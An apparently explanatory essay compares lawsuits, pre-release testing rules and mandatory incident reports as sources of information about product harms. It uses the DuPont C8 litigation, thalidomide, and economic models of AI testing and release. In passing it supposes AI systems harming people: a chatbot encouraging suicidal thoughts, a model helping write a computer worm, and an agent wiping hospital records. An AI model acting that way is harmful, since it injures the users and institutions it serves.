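# Lawsuits, Pre-release Rules and Incident Reports as Ways to Learn About AI Harms

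## How lawsuits, pre-release rules and incident reports produce information

Product safety law aims to prevent products from hurting people and to compensate those who are hurt anyway. It also produces information about harms. People can do little about a drug that damages the liver, or a fuel tank that catches fire in a rear-end collision, until someone discovers the problem. The same is true of harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts, or a general-purpose model helping a criminal write a computer worm.

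Three legal channels produce information about AI harms. People who believe a product injured them can sue its maker. A pre-release rule requires the maker to test the product, document it or get approval before offering it to users. Mandatory incident reporting requires the maker to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events within a set time.

Most of these lawsuits rest on tort law, which lets people sue for money when they are injured by a civil wrong such as negligence. Product liability is the part of tort law that makes sellers liable for defective design, manufacture or warnings. Tort law already applies to AI without new legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone, including the companies building the most capable models, owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their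 activities foreseeably endanger.

### An injury lawsuit, step by step

A US suit begins with a complaint, in which the injured person (the plaintiff) describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. According to the federal judiciary's website, the complaint and nearly all later filings are available through PACER, the courts' online records system, unless a judge has sealed them. The allegation is therefore public almost from the start, but the plaintiff has to write it using information available to outsiders, such as medical records, the product itself and saved conversations with a chatbot.

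The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, and can first file a motion to dismiss. The usual grounds are that the court lacks authority over the case, that the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, that the law recognises no such claim, or that the plaintiff cannot show a personal injury connected to the matter. If the judge agrees, the case usually ends before the company has to disclose its files. Claims about new kinds of harm are more likely to be dismissed, because courts may not yet have held that the law covers them. Because the plaintiff must show an injury, ordinarily nobody has a case after a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

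The next step, discovery, makes lawsuits interesting as a source of information because each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In federal courts, Rule 26, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets each side obtain any information that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged (confidential exchanges between lawyer and client are the main example of privilege). The information does not have to be admissible at trial. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which a witness answers their questions under oath while a court reporter takes down every word, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes.

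Several limits matter for what comes out:

- A company must volunteer only the material it may use to support its own side. Documents that hurt it emerge when the plaintiff's lawyers ask for them, so the lawyers need some idea of what to ask for.
- A company can hire a scientist to look into a suspected harm in preparation for trial, decide not to call that scientist as a witness, and ordinarily keep the findings from the plaintiff. Only exceptional circumstances change this.
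- For good cause, a judge can issue a protective order, which keeps trade secrets and other confidential research or commercial information from the public. The plaintiff's lawyers may then know a great deal that they cannot repeat.

Even without such an order, what the parties exchange in discovery is not part of the trial record, and journalists have no right to attend depositions.

Documents seldom prove by themselves that a product caused an injury, so both sides hire experts. An expert hired to testify must sign a written report that gives every opinion they will offer, their reasons, the data they considered and their fee. By default the report is due at least 90 days before trial, and the other side may then question the expert under oath. The expert therefore has to set out the causal argument in full, and the other side can challenge it. A judge decides which evidence a jury may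 hear.

U.S. Courts reports that the "overwhelming majority" of cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. One such order is summary judgment, which a judge grants when the parties have no factual dispute that needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. The briefs go into the case file, so the public can read documents from discovery that are attached to them. When the parties settle, the public record often does not even show that they did, and the evidence, the terms and the sum may all stay private. If the case does go to trial, witnesses testify in open court and the jury decides whether it is more likely than not that the defendant is responsible. The verdict gives only a yes or no and an amount of money, so the exhibits and testimony are more useful to anyone trying to understand the product.

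### Pre-release rules and incident reports

Under a pre-release rule, officials or legislators first decide what the maker must examine. The maker or an outside laboratory runs the tests. The maker then files the results or keeps them ready for inspection, and an official may review them and ask for more. Officials' power varies. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish safety standards from licensing. Officials enforce safety standards by monitoring companies and penalising those that fall short. Under licensing, a company must seek permission before it develops or releases a system.

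Information can be lost at each step. Nobody tests for a danger that nobody thought to list. The people or conditions in the test may differ from those the product meets later. The official mostly sees what the company chose to measure and write up. Publishing the results is a separate decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists among possible safeguards both giving models to the government for testing before release and telling the public about evaluations and risks. A country could adopt the first without the second, which would inform officials but not the public.

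An incident report starts when a user, a doctor or an employee notices that something went wrong. Word of the event has to reach the staff who handle reports at the company, who decide whether it fits the legal definition, fill in a form and send it before the deadline. The authority compares the report with others and asks follow-up questions if it has the staff and the legal power. An event can go unreported because nobody noticed it, nobody connected it with the product, or the company read the definition narrowly. Still, lawmakers can write the definition to include near misses, and the reporter does not have to prove that the product caused the event. Both features make reports easier to produce than complaints, but also less thorough.

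### Five measures

Comparing the channels takes more than asking which one "works". Five measures cover most of what people disagree about.

Detection lag is the time between the first harm and when people who can act on it learn of it. Missed harms are real harms that a channel does not reveal. False alarms are harms that a channel wrongly links to a product. Depth of detail is how much the information covers beyond the event itself, including how the product failed, what the company knew and which alternatives it rejected. Publicity is how much of the information people outside the case or agency can read.

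Lawsuits can miss many harms even where the right to sue is well established. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994) cites work by the economist Patricia Danzon on patients admitted to California hospitals in 1974. Roughly one in 126 patients was injured by negligent care. At most one in ten of those injured filed a claim, and 40 percent of the claims led to payment.

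False alarms depend heavily on the base rate, which is how often an injury occurs among comparable people who do not use the product. Suppose that 100 in every million people of a certain age have a stroke in a given month, and that a million such people take up a new product. About 100 of them will have strokes that month even if the product is harmless, and some will blame the product. If the product raises the risk by a fifth, there will be about 120 strokes, and nobody can tell which 20 are the extra ones. The chance that the product was responsible for any one victim's stroke is one in six, well short of the "more likely than not" standard. Every suit could therefore fail while the product injured 20 people a month, and only a comparison with non-users would show the harm.

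This problem does not arise with signature harms, which are injuries so rare without the product that a few cases are enough to reveal the cause. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual*, a post on a legal blog, quotes a slightly stricter definition from the handbook that US judges use for scientific evidence, which says signature diseases "do not occur without exposure to an agent". Mesothelioma, a cancer that is very uncommon in people who never encountered asbestos, comes close to meeting that definition. Suicide, fraud and road deaths are among the harms that people now attribute to AI, but they were all common before it, so they are not signature harms.

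### Where the time goes

Detection lag is easier to compare when split into stages, because a channel may be quick at one stage and useless at another. First the harm occurs, and someone suspects the product. Someone with power to investigate then hears of the suspicion, and that person or a litigant obtains evidence from inside the company. Finally, the public learns of the harm.

| Stage | Lawsuit | Pre-release rule | Incident report |
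|---|---|---|---|
| From harm to suspicion | Little help to the first victim; a well-publicised complaint can alert later ones | Can reveal the danger before any harm; no direct help if the tests missed it | Helps once enough reports accumulate to show a pattern |
| From suspicion to someone with power to investigate | Slow: a victim must find a lawyer and file | Little effect, except that an authority already knows the product | Greatest gain, because the law sets a deadline |
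| From there to internal evidence | Greatest gain, but only if the case reaches discovery | Test results may already be on file | Limited to the form and any follow-up questions |
| From internal evidence to the public | Through court filings or trial; often never | Depends on a duty to publish | Depends on a duty to publish |

In a lawsuit, the order of the stages can change. The public may read the accusation in the complaint long before anyone has seen an internal document, and may never see the documents. Whether that counts as early detection depends on who needs to act. A parent may stop a child from using a chatbot because of an accusation alone, but an agency that wants to order a redesign will probably need more evidence.

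The first stage is hard for any channel that starts only after harm has occurred. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system, and so would not know whom to sue or that there was an AI incident to report. They also say that a tort claim often takes several years or even decades to go from filing to final judgment. Information can emerge sooner, because discovery comes well before judgment, but a general-purpose model may have had several successors by then.

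### Shavell's comparison, and what it leaves out

The standard framework for choosing between lawsuits and regulation comes from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983). The paper names four factors: whether private parties know more about the risk than the regulator, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. Liability works better when private parties know more, can pay and would be sued. Regulation works better when these conditions don't hold, which is typically the case for health and environmental hazards.

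A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three factors into a small model. A party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants the total of the two costs, *x + p(x)h*, to be as low as possible. A party that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else:

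*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that a suit follows the harm and *y* is what the party owns. A firm with $60,000 and an even chance of facing suit will treat a possible $100,000 injury as if it were a $30,000 one, and take too little care. A defendant that can't pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and those damages don't fully deter it. The chance of escaping suit weakens deterrence further.

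The regulator in the model cannot tell how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability alone does better than a uniform standard when parties own $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of suit, and also when they own $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance. The standard does better at $60,000 and 50 percent. In the first two cases, using both does better than using either alone. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of suit leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires.

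The model omits administrative costs, but Shavell counts them in favour of liability because courts have work to do only after harm has occurred. Rose-Ackerman infers that tort law may be the cheaper way to control very unlikely events. This advantage shrinks if the harm would be enormous, because the injurer then cannot pay for it.

Shavell's framework does not explain how harms come to be known, because it mostly treats knowledge as given. In the basic model, each party knows the harm it could do. In an extension, the regulator alone knows one component of the risk, and Shavell assumes that it does not share this information because such information can be too complex or technical to convey. Nobody in either version learns anything from a test, a report or a lawsuit.

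If these channels create knowledge, the same factors also affect how much is learned. When harm is hard to trace, a lawsuit is unlikely, which weakens deterrence and also means that no complaint is filed and no lawyer requests the documents. A lawyer paid a share of the damages has little reason to sue an injurer with no money, so that injurer's files probably stay closed too. Liability saves on administration because courts do no work until someone is hurt, but they also find out nothing before then. A testing regime spends money on products that turn out to be safe, but it produces information about them before anyone uses them.

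## The case for lawsuits

Courts learn about a dangerous product only after it has hurt someone. That delay matters less when the maker already knew of the danger and kept quiet, since tests and reports that depend on the maker's honesty may then reveal nothing. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that when a manufacturer conceals the information others need to judge its product, a lawsuit may be the only way to get a safer one. Wagner writes that most academics and most of the public expect regulators to do better than courts at making risky products safe, and thinks they are sometimes wrong.

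### Why a lawyer might find what an agency misses

The maker runs the tests, receives the complaints and employs the people who notice the first problems. An agency could demand this information, but it may lack the staff, the legal power or the will. *Tort Reform*, a defence of lawsuits by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, calls US regulators "grossly underfunded and understaffed".

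Industrial chemicals show how a regulator's lack of power can matter. Cecot (2020) explains in *The Data Gap* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, but generally did not require companies to supply toxicity data.

Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client wins, so they earn nothing if the case fails. They therefore choose cases carefully, and once they take one, they have a reason to read through large volumes of company documents for a memo that could win it. Discovery gives them a legal right to request those documents.

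The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, in a 2022 Jotwell review of an article by Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav, describes such lawyers as well equipped to connect scattered facts and cultivate whistleblowers. One of the article's examples is Lance Cooper, who represented the family of Brooke Melton and uncovered a faulty ignition switch in her 2005 Chevrolet. General Motors eventually recalled about 8.7 million vehicles.

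Lawsuits reveal less when a company never studied a risk, because it has little to hand over. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that current liability law can reward that kind of ignorance.

### The DuPont litigation

The litigation over the chemical PFOA, or C8, is probably the clearest illustration of Wagner's argument. DuPont had used C8 for Teflon products since 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Lahav's *The Knowledge Remedy* describes how the case began. Around 1996, cattle on Earl Tennant's farm started losing weight, growing tumours and dying. The creek they drank from had begun to foam. It ran beside a DuPont landfill, on land that Tennant's family had sold to the company. Tennant sued in 1999 for private nuisance, an old claim for interference with the use of one's land. He had never heard of C8, and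 his lawyer, Robert Bilott, needed many months of discovery just to learn that it existed.

The documents that Bilott obtained showed that DuPont had known a good deal:

- In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies, and obtained the first direct human evidence that C8 crosses the placenta.
- During the 1980s it learned that C8 might cause cancer. Its supplier, 3M, had warned of possible hazards, and DuPont moved women who were pregnant or might become pregnant away from the chemical.
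- By 1987 it understood that drinking water in nearby homes exceeded its own exposure guideline. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.
- Company staff discussed the risks in meetings and decided against further study, because C8 was so useful and profitable.

A reporting duty already covered this information. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to inform the EPA immediately when it learns something that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. According to a 2005 EPA memorandum on the case, the agency also asked DuPont in May 1997 for "known toxicological information" about C8 under the plant's hazardous-waste permit. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 data. The EPA learned of the data on 6 March 2001, when Bilott sent copies. By then DuPont had held the data for almost twenty years, and Tennant's suit was about two years old.

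This case supports Wagner's argument more strongly than a case of simple regulatory neglect would, because DuPont withheld the data despite a reporting duty set by Congress and a specific request from officials. Bilott succeeded because he could demand documents and his client's claim depended on them. However, by 2000 the EPA was already looking into PFOS, a related chemical, so it might have got to C8 eventually.

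### Making the defendant pay for research

The documents showed that DuPont had reason to worry about C8, but not that C8 had made anyone ill. The human evidence on birth defects, for example, came from seven exposed workers. Two of their children had birth defects, but seven cases are too few to establish a cause. When residents brought a class action over their drinking water in 2001, they blamed C8 for more than thirty diseases, although no epidemiological study had linked it to any of them.

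The trial court ordered DuPont to pay for testing the residents' blood. An appeals court reversed the order, on the principle that each side pays to prove its own case. But the EPA then took action against DuPont, television journalists covered the story, and the West Virginia courts let the plaintiffs use emails in which DuPont's lawyers had written, "Our story is not a good one." DuPont settled. In February 2005 a judge approved terms that included water filters and money for an independent health study, according to West Virginia University, which later took over managing the data.

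The parties agreed in advance to be bound by the study's result. If a panel of scientists found a "probable link" between C8 and a disease, DuPont would concede general causation, meaning that the chemical can cause that disease. Residents would still have to prove that it had caused their own illness. If the panel found no link, the residents would give up their claims.

Researchers collected blood samples and health information from about 69,000 people. Claims Journal's *C8 Science Panel Releases Final Report in West Virginia* (2012) reported the last of the three-member panel's findings, which added high cholesterol to the diseases linked to C8, a list that already included thyroid disease. The panel found a probable link between C8 and six diseases, including some cancers. It found no probable link to several other conditions, including high blood pressure and coronary artery disease.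 The West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* reported that class members could no longer sue over diseases the panel had not linked to C8. About 3,500 personal injury suits followed over the six linked diseases.

Lahav calls this kind of arrangement a knowledge remedy, in which a court makes a wrongdoer pay to produce information that does not yet exist. Discovery, by contrast, can only bring out information a company already has. Lahav would have courts first require evidence of wrongdoing and a problem of proof, which usually stems from the defendant's control of the information. The economic argument for the remedy is that a health study is a public good. Residents, regulators, other victims and even rival companies can all use the results, so no single plaintiff has enough reason to pay for the study. Cecot puts the cost of the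 C8 study at $20 million.

Lahav describes a similar, older case in which Oregon cherry growers sued an aluminium plant in 1961 over its smoke. On appeal, the company submitted tests that appeared to show lower emissions, but it had run them during a month when the plant was shut. The appeals court ordered a new trial at the company's expense, and the trial court then made the company fund the growers' research into cleaner technology at European plants.

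The C8 litigation shows how much a lawsuit can reveal when a judge lets it proceed, but such outcomes are rare. Cecot thinks most US courts today would throw out a suit like the residents', because judges rarely certify a class without scientific data linking the substance to the harm. Even Tennant's case ended in a confidential settlement, and sealing might have kept the evidence from the public if Bilott had not already sent it to the EPA.

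The lawsuit also led the EPA to enforce the reporting rule that DuPont had ignored. The agency filed complaints against the company in 2004, and the final settlement covered eight violations, seven of them failures to report a substantial risk. The theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the placenta data alone was $183.8 million, counting every day from June 1981 to March 2001. The EPA accepted $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on research and school chemistry projects. It feared that a judge might apply a five-year time limit, which would have cut the maximum for those data to about $16.6 million, or might doubt that DuPont's silence had directly disrupted the agency's work.

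Even so, this was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. The agency recorded a "significant increase" in risk reports from industry after it filed the first complaint. DuPont stood to lose more to the residents. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA* mentions a $108 million reserve for their settlement, and medical monitoring that could cost up to $235 million more.

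### How a lawsuit changes what officials see

An agency may already have the facts about several harms and still treat them as unrelated accidents. Timothy Lytton, a law professor, argues that lawsuits can change this. His *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policymaking* (2008) lists six ways suits influence policy. Besides producing information, they can frame a problem as an institution's failure, put it on officials' agendas, fill gaps in regulation, push an industry to regulate itself, and let different jurisdictions try different approaches.

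The framing effect is easiest to see in suits against the Catholic Church. Lytton (2007), in *Clergy Sexual Abuse Litigation*, found that before the first suits in the 1980s, there was little local coverage of abuse by priests, no national coverage and few prosecutions. In 1984 a Louisiana family, the Gastals, refused a confidential settlement and sued both the priest who had abused their child and his superiors. Naming the superiors shifted the story from one priest's crimes to what the diocese had known and done.

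Journalists trusted discovery documents and testimony, and each new stage of a case gave them something to report. The coverage encouraged more victims to sue, which led to more coverage. Prosecutors, state legislators and the Church itself then took up the problem. Lytton also acknowledges that fear of litigation led some Church officials to conceal information they might otherwise have disclosed.

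Dramatic allegations can attract coverage even when they are false, so framing can mislead officials as well as inform them. In the clergy cases, personnel files supported the allegations. In *A Systems Theory of Tort Law*, Lytton (2025) argues against treating courts and agencies as alternatives. Lytton uses outbreaks of food poisoning from contaminated leafy greens to argue that lawsuits, press coverage, insurers and consumer advocates together shaped the safety standards that growers now follow. The C8 case fits this account fairly well, since Bilott found the documents but the EPA had the power to punish DuPont for withholding them.

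### Negligence and general-purpose AI

Tennant could file a suit without knowing what was in his creek, and this may be the most useful feature of tort law for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence claims, which allege that someone caused an injury by failing to take reasonable care. The article is about foundation models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Ramakrishnan calls them "polymathic", because one model works across many fields, and "protean", because it can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent.

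A legislator who writes a testing rule for such a model has to guess which of its many uses might go wrong. Negligence law can address failures that no official predicted. If a user is harmed by following a model's dangerous diet advice, or an agent wipes a hospital's records, the injured person can ask a court to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Product liability law is less flexible, since it may not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, or one that uses a model only inside the company.

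Much of the legal scholarship on AI prefers strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Ramakrishnan objects that negligence takes better account of the benefits risky activities bring to other people. Negligence suits also produce more information, because to show carelessness a plaintiff has to find out what the developer tested, what its staff warned about and which precautions it turned down. Under strict liability, the lawyers can concentrate on the injury and its cause.

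One of Ramakrishnan's proposed reforms could weaken this advantage. It would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. This would help victims who cannot see inside the company, but it would also give their lawyers less reason to reconstruct the company's decisions.

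AI harms can be harder to trace than the harm from C8. Tennant had dead cattle and a foaming creek beside a landfill, so he knew whom to suspect. A parent who finds months of chatbot conversations on a child's phone is in a similar position, and such families have begun to sue. Negligence law is flexible, but that does not help victims of AI-assisted fraud, who may have no idea whom to sue.

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is enough and also calls for regulation before release. The threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that hardly anyone else can study.

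### The objection from markets and regulators

Shavell, whose early papers compared liability with regulation, later became one of the best-known sceptics of product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that lawsuits should be credited only with the safety they add to what markets and regulators already provide. For widely sold products such as cars and drugs, they think this added safety is often too small to justify the expense of litigation.

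They argue that companies already have a strong reason to be careful, because sales can collapse when a product seems dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90 percent of its sales in 1996 when its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's US sales dropped by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

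They also cite empirical studies of several widely sold products, none of which found that product liability had measurably improved safety. For every dollar that victims receive through the system, more than a dollar goes to legal expenses. Consumers bear these costs through higher prices, and many of them already have insurance that would cover at least part of their losses.

The studies are the most serious part of this challenge, because they bear directly on whether lawsuits make people safer. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because Tylenol and Odwalla made people sick quickly, in ways that doctors could trace to a product. Polinsky and Shavell accept that markets respond weakly when harms are infrequent, hard to trace, delayed by many years or concealed, and these are the conditions that Wagner has in mind. The Audi example is even evidence against relying on markets. A later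 US government study attributed the sudden acceleration to drivers, so consumers may have punished the company for a defect that its cars did not have.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal, disputing both Polinsky and Shavell's reading of the evidence and their list of benefits. Polinsky and Shavell count three benefits: safer products, prices that reflect risk, and compensation. They set fairness aside, as economists usually do, and do not count the discovery of hidden facts as a separate benefit.

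That omission affects their central comparison, because buyers can punish a company only for what they know about. *Reputation and Litigation* (Baker and Choi, 2013) models a firm that sells to a succession of customers who cannot observe how much effort it puts into quality. If the firm promises to pay damages, customers sue when quality is low, and later customers learn from those suits and can buy elsewhere. Some of the discipline that Polinsky and Shavell credit to the market may therefore depend on lawsuits. The model shows only that this can happen, and it gives no reason to dismiss the studies that found no gain in safety.

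Polinsky and Shavell also make an exception for strangers, people a company injures without ever having sold them anything. They consider the case for liability stronger there because the company loses no customers by injuring them. Tennant and his neighbours were strangers in this sense, since DuPont's waste harmed them whether or not they bought its products. Polinsky and Shavell, the best-known critics of product liability, could therefore largely accept Tennant's lawsuit, which is the best example of what lawsuits can uncover.

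By their reasoning, some features of AI weaken the case for lawsuits and others strengthen it. Popular chatbots are widely sold and the press watches them closely, so a developer can lose customers over a visible injury to a user even without a lawsuit. But regulation is weaker than it is for cars or drugs, and Ramakrishnan describes the rules on developing and releasing foundation models as "anemic". Many of the people at risk also aren't customers. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car, or the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped to write, may never have bought anything from the developer and so can't respond by buying from someone else.

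## The case for testing before release, and the reply that some harms appear only in use

If DuPont had never studied C8, Bilott would have found much less in its files, and residents would still have had to show that the chemical could make people ill. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that this burden of proof gives manufacturers a reason not to study whether their products are harmful. A rule that requires them to test before they sell removes that option.

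### Why an untested product can be safer to sell

A person with cancer who blames a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that it can cause the disease. Some courts insist on studies of exposed people. Victims can rarely pay for such research, and the US government does little of it. By 1987 it had run animal cancer tests on only 308 substances, and each study took roughly six to eight years. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do the research, but the results could become evidence against it.

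Testing a chemical for cancer risk cost a firm $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. A bad result gives plaintiffs the proof they lacked. A good result brings in few sales, because customers tend to assume products are safe anyway, and rivals selling the same chemical can use the finding for free. Some courts excuse a firm whose research met the "state of the art", but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose the court. A firm whose testing fell slightly short could lose that defence and have its own results used against it. Wagner adds that managers who put off testing may have changed jobs long before anyone falls ill.

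This reasoning applies to diseases that develop slowly and have many possible causes. Wagner makes an exception for injuries that appear immediately and for signature harms, which victims can usually trace to their cause without the company's help.

The best evidence that firms choose ignorance is a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. It found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals then in commerce, compared with 38 percent of pesticides and 25 percent of drugs (including the ingredients of each), which generally had to be tested before sale. The comparison is imperfect, since firms might test a drug more carefully than a solvent even without a rule. But the survey also found that chemicals made in large volumes were no better tested than the rest. If fear of lawsuits drove research, one would expect firms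 to do more of it on the chemicals that reach the most people.

Requiring firms to report what they know does not solve this problem. Makers of new chemicals had to send the EPA any safety tests they had run, but only about 17 percent of their notices included information on long-term effects. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental law makes the problem worse, because officials are more likely to respond to bad news with fines and restrictions than with rewards.

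A duty to test can be enforced through the courts, without an official who approves products, as Wagner proposed in 1997. Under that proposal, if a firm had skipped basic testing, which might mean one or two short laboratory studies, a plaintiff would have to show only exposure to the product and a serious illness that it might plausibly cause. The firm would then have to prove that its product did not cause the illness. A firm that had run a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe would be immune from suit. In the later article on deliberate ignorance, Wagner builds instead on Lahav's knowledge remedy.

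A chatbot developer is probably less protected by not studying a risk than a chemical company is, because transcripts exist whether or not the developer studied it. But a transcript does not show whether the conversation changed what happened next. To judge that, a court would want to know how the product affects vulnerable users in general, and the developer can still choose not to research this.

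### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide is the standard example of a pre-release rule that worked. The drug, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in many other countries. Taken early in pregnancy, it caused severe birth defects, especially of the limbs, in thousands of children. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Under the law then, an application took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more. Her review was still open when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. The American company had already given tablets to doctors for supposed trials, so some American children were harmed, but far fewer than in West Germany.

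Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments required the FDA to approve each new drug before it could be sold, and required the company to show through controlled studies that the drug was both safe and effective.

Thalidomide only partly supports the case for testing before release. Kelsey's early concern was nerve damage, which doctors in Britain had reported in patients taking the drug. No test in the American application revealed the birth defects. Doctors in West Germany and Australia recognised them in newborn babies about four years after the drug went on sale, even though defects of this kind were otherwise very rare. The American rule delayed the drug long enough for the danger to be discovered through harm to people in other countries. Waiting greatly benefits a country when others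 use a product first, but that can't happen when the product launches nearly everywhere at once, as a chatbot can.

### Testing, approval and limited liability

Testing before release can be justified even if firms hide nothing. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a company that bears too little of the harm it might cause. The company can sell an AI product to *N* people at a price equal to the benefit *u* that each of them gains. Each additional user may impose some harm on everyone, including people who don't use the product. The paper's examples include fraud and political polarisation. The size of the harm is unknown, but its expected value is *H* per person affected.

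Leaving aside harm to the user, the company wants to release the product if *u* is at least *H*, because it counts only the harm it suffers. Society, which includes the company and all *N* people, should want a release only if *u* is at least *(N + 1)H*. Many products fall between those thresholds, and the company will sell them even though society would be better off without them.

In the first of two periods, the company can release the product to everyone or only to a limited group. The paper calls limited release beta testing, a term that also covers red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. A larger test group is more likely to reveal something about the harm, and a large enough group is certain to. In the second period, the product is either released to everyone or withdrawn.

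Making a company pay for all the damage it does works if the company has the money and agrees with society about the risk. Suppose a product would bring in $100 million in sales but has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so nobody should release it untested, and a company liable for the full amount would hold it back. But a company that can't pay more than its revenue expects to pay only $10 million, so it would release the product.

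The cap also removes the company's financial reason to test. If the product proves harmful, the company pays the whole $100 million in damages and is left with nothing, just as if it had never sold the product, so knowing in advance is worth nothing to it. For society, a reliable test would be worth $90 million on average, because it would prevent the disaster and still allow the product's release in the other nine cases out of ten. Shavell's judgment-proof firm takes too little care, and it also has too little reason to find out whether its product is harmful.

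Raising the liability cap would not be enough if the company is too optimistic. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent expects to pay $20 million even under unlimited liability, so it still releases the system. A tax charged in advance could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew the company's true estimate, which the company would gain by misstating.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour mandatory testing combined with regulatory approval. The regulator clears a product immediately if the uncertainty is low. Otherwise it limits how many people may use the product during the test, then approves or withdraws it depending on the results. In the 2025 version of the paper, this combination reaches the social optimum even when liability is limited. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also let developers choose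 how far to depart from existing technology. In that version, the combination gets testing and release right for any given product but only comes near the optimum, because developers may build products that are too risky. The regulator can't credibly threaten to reject all of these, because once such a product exists, releasing it may do more good than harm.

The model behind the optimality result measures welfare by society's beliefs about the risk and gives the regulator those same beliefs, so letting the regulator decide is bound to look good. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant firms might capture a real regulator and that the harms are hard to measure. The argument about limited liability is stronger because it requires only that the worst damage exceed what the company can pay.

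### If only use reveals the harm

Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if evidence will arrive. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes this point against a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which uncertainty about AI shrinks over time whether or not anyone uses it. Gans calls that "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use, and more use makes discovery more likely. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly says that the way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

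Under learning by doing, a regulator who delays a product for a year gives up a year of benefits and learns nothing. Releasing the product may cause harm, but it also reveals whether the product is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful product, the losses stop after the first year, while a safe product continues to produce benefits. Early release can therefore be worthwhile even when the first year is likely to do more harm than good. If nobody can withdraw the product, the regulator learns of any harm too late to do much about it.

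Suppose, to illustrate Gans's set-up, that a product yields $100 million in benefits in each of two years. There is an even chance that it also does $250 million in damage each year, and one year of full use reveals whether it does. The first year loses $25 million on average, which is $100 million in benefits minus half of $250 million. If the product can be withdrawn, the second year is worth $100 million when the product is safe and nothing when it is harmful, for an average of $50 million. Early release therefore gains $25 million on average over the two years. Waiting a year gains nothing, because the regulator would have no new information and would reject the product to avoid the same expected loss.

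If the product cannot be withdrawn, the second year brings either a $100 million gain or a $150 million loss. That averages to another $25 million loss, so early release now costs $50 million in total and waiting is better. With these numbers, releasing the product to only part of the public at first also loses money, whatever the share. This result relies on Gans's assumption that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of people using the product.

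Now add a laboratory test that takes a year, catches some share of harmful products and never condemns a safe one.

| Policy | Expected value if the product can be withdrawn | Expected value if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | +$25 million | −$50 million |
| Wait without a test | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of harmful products | +$12.5 million | +$12.5 million |
| Wait for a test that catches all of them | +$50 million | +$50 million |

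If a product can be withdrawn after release, waiting for the test is better than releasing immediately only if the test catches more than two-thirds of harmful products. The threshold falls to one-third if the product cannot be withdrawn.

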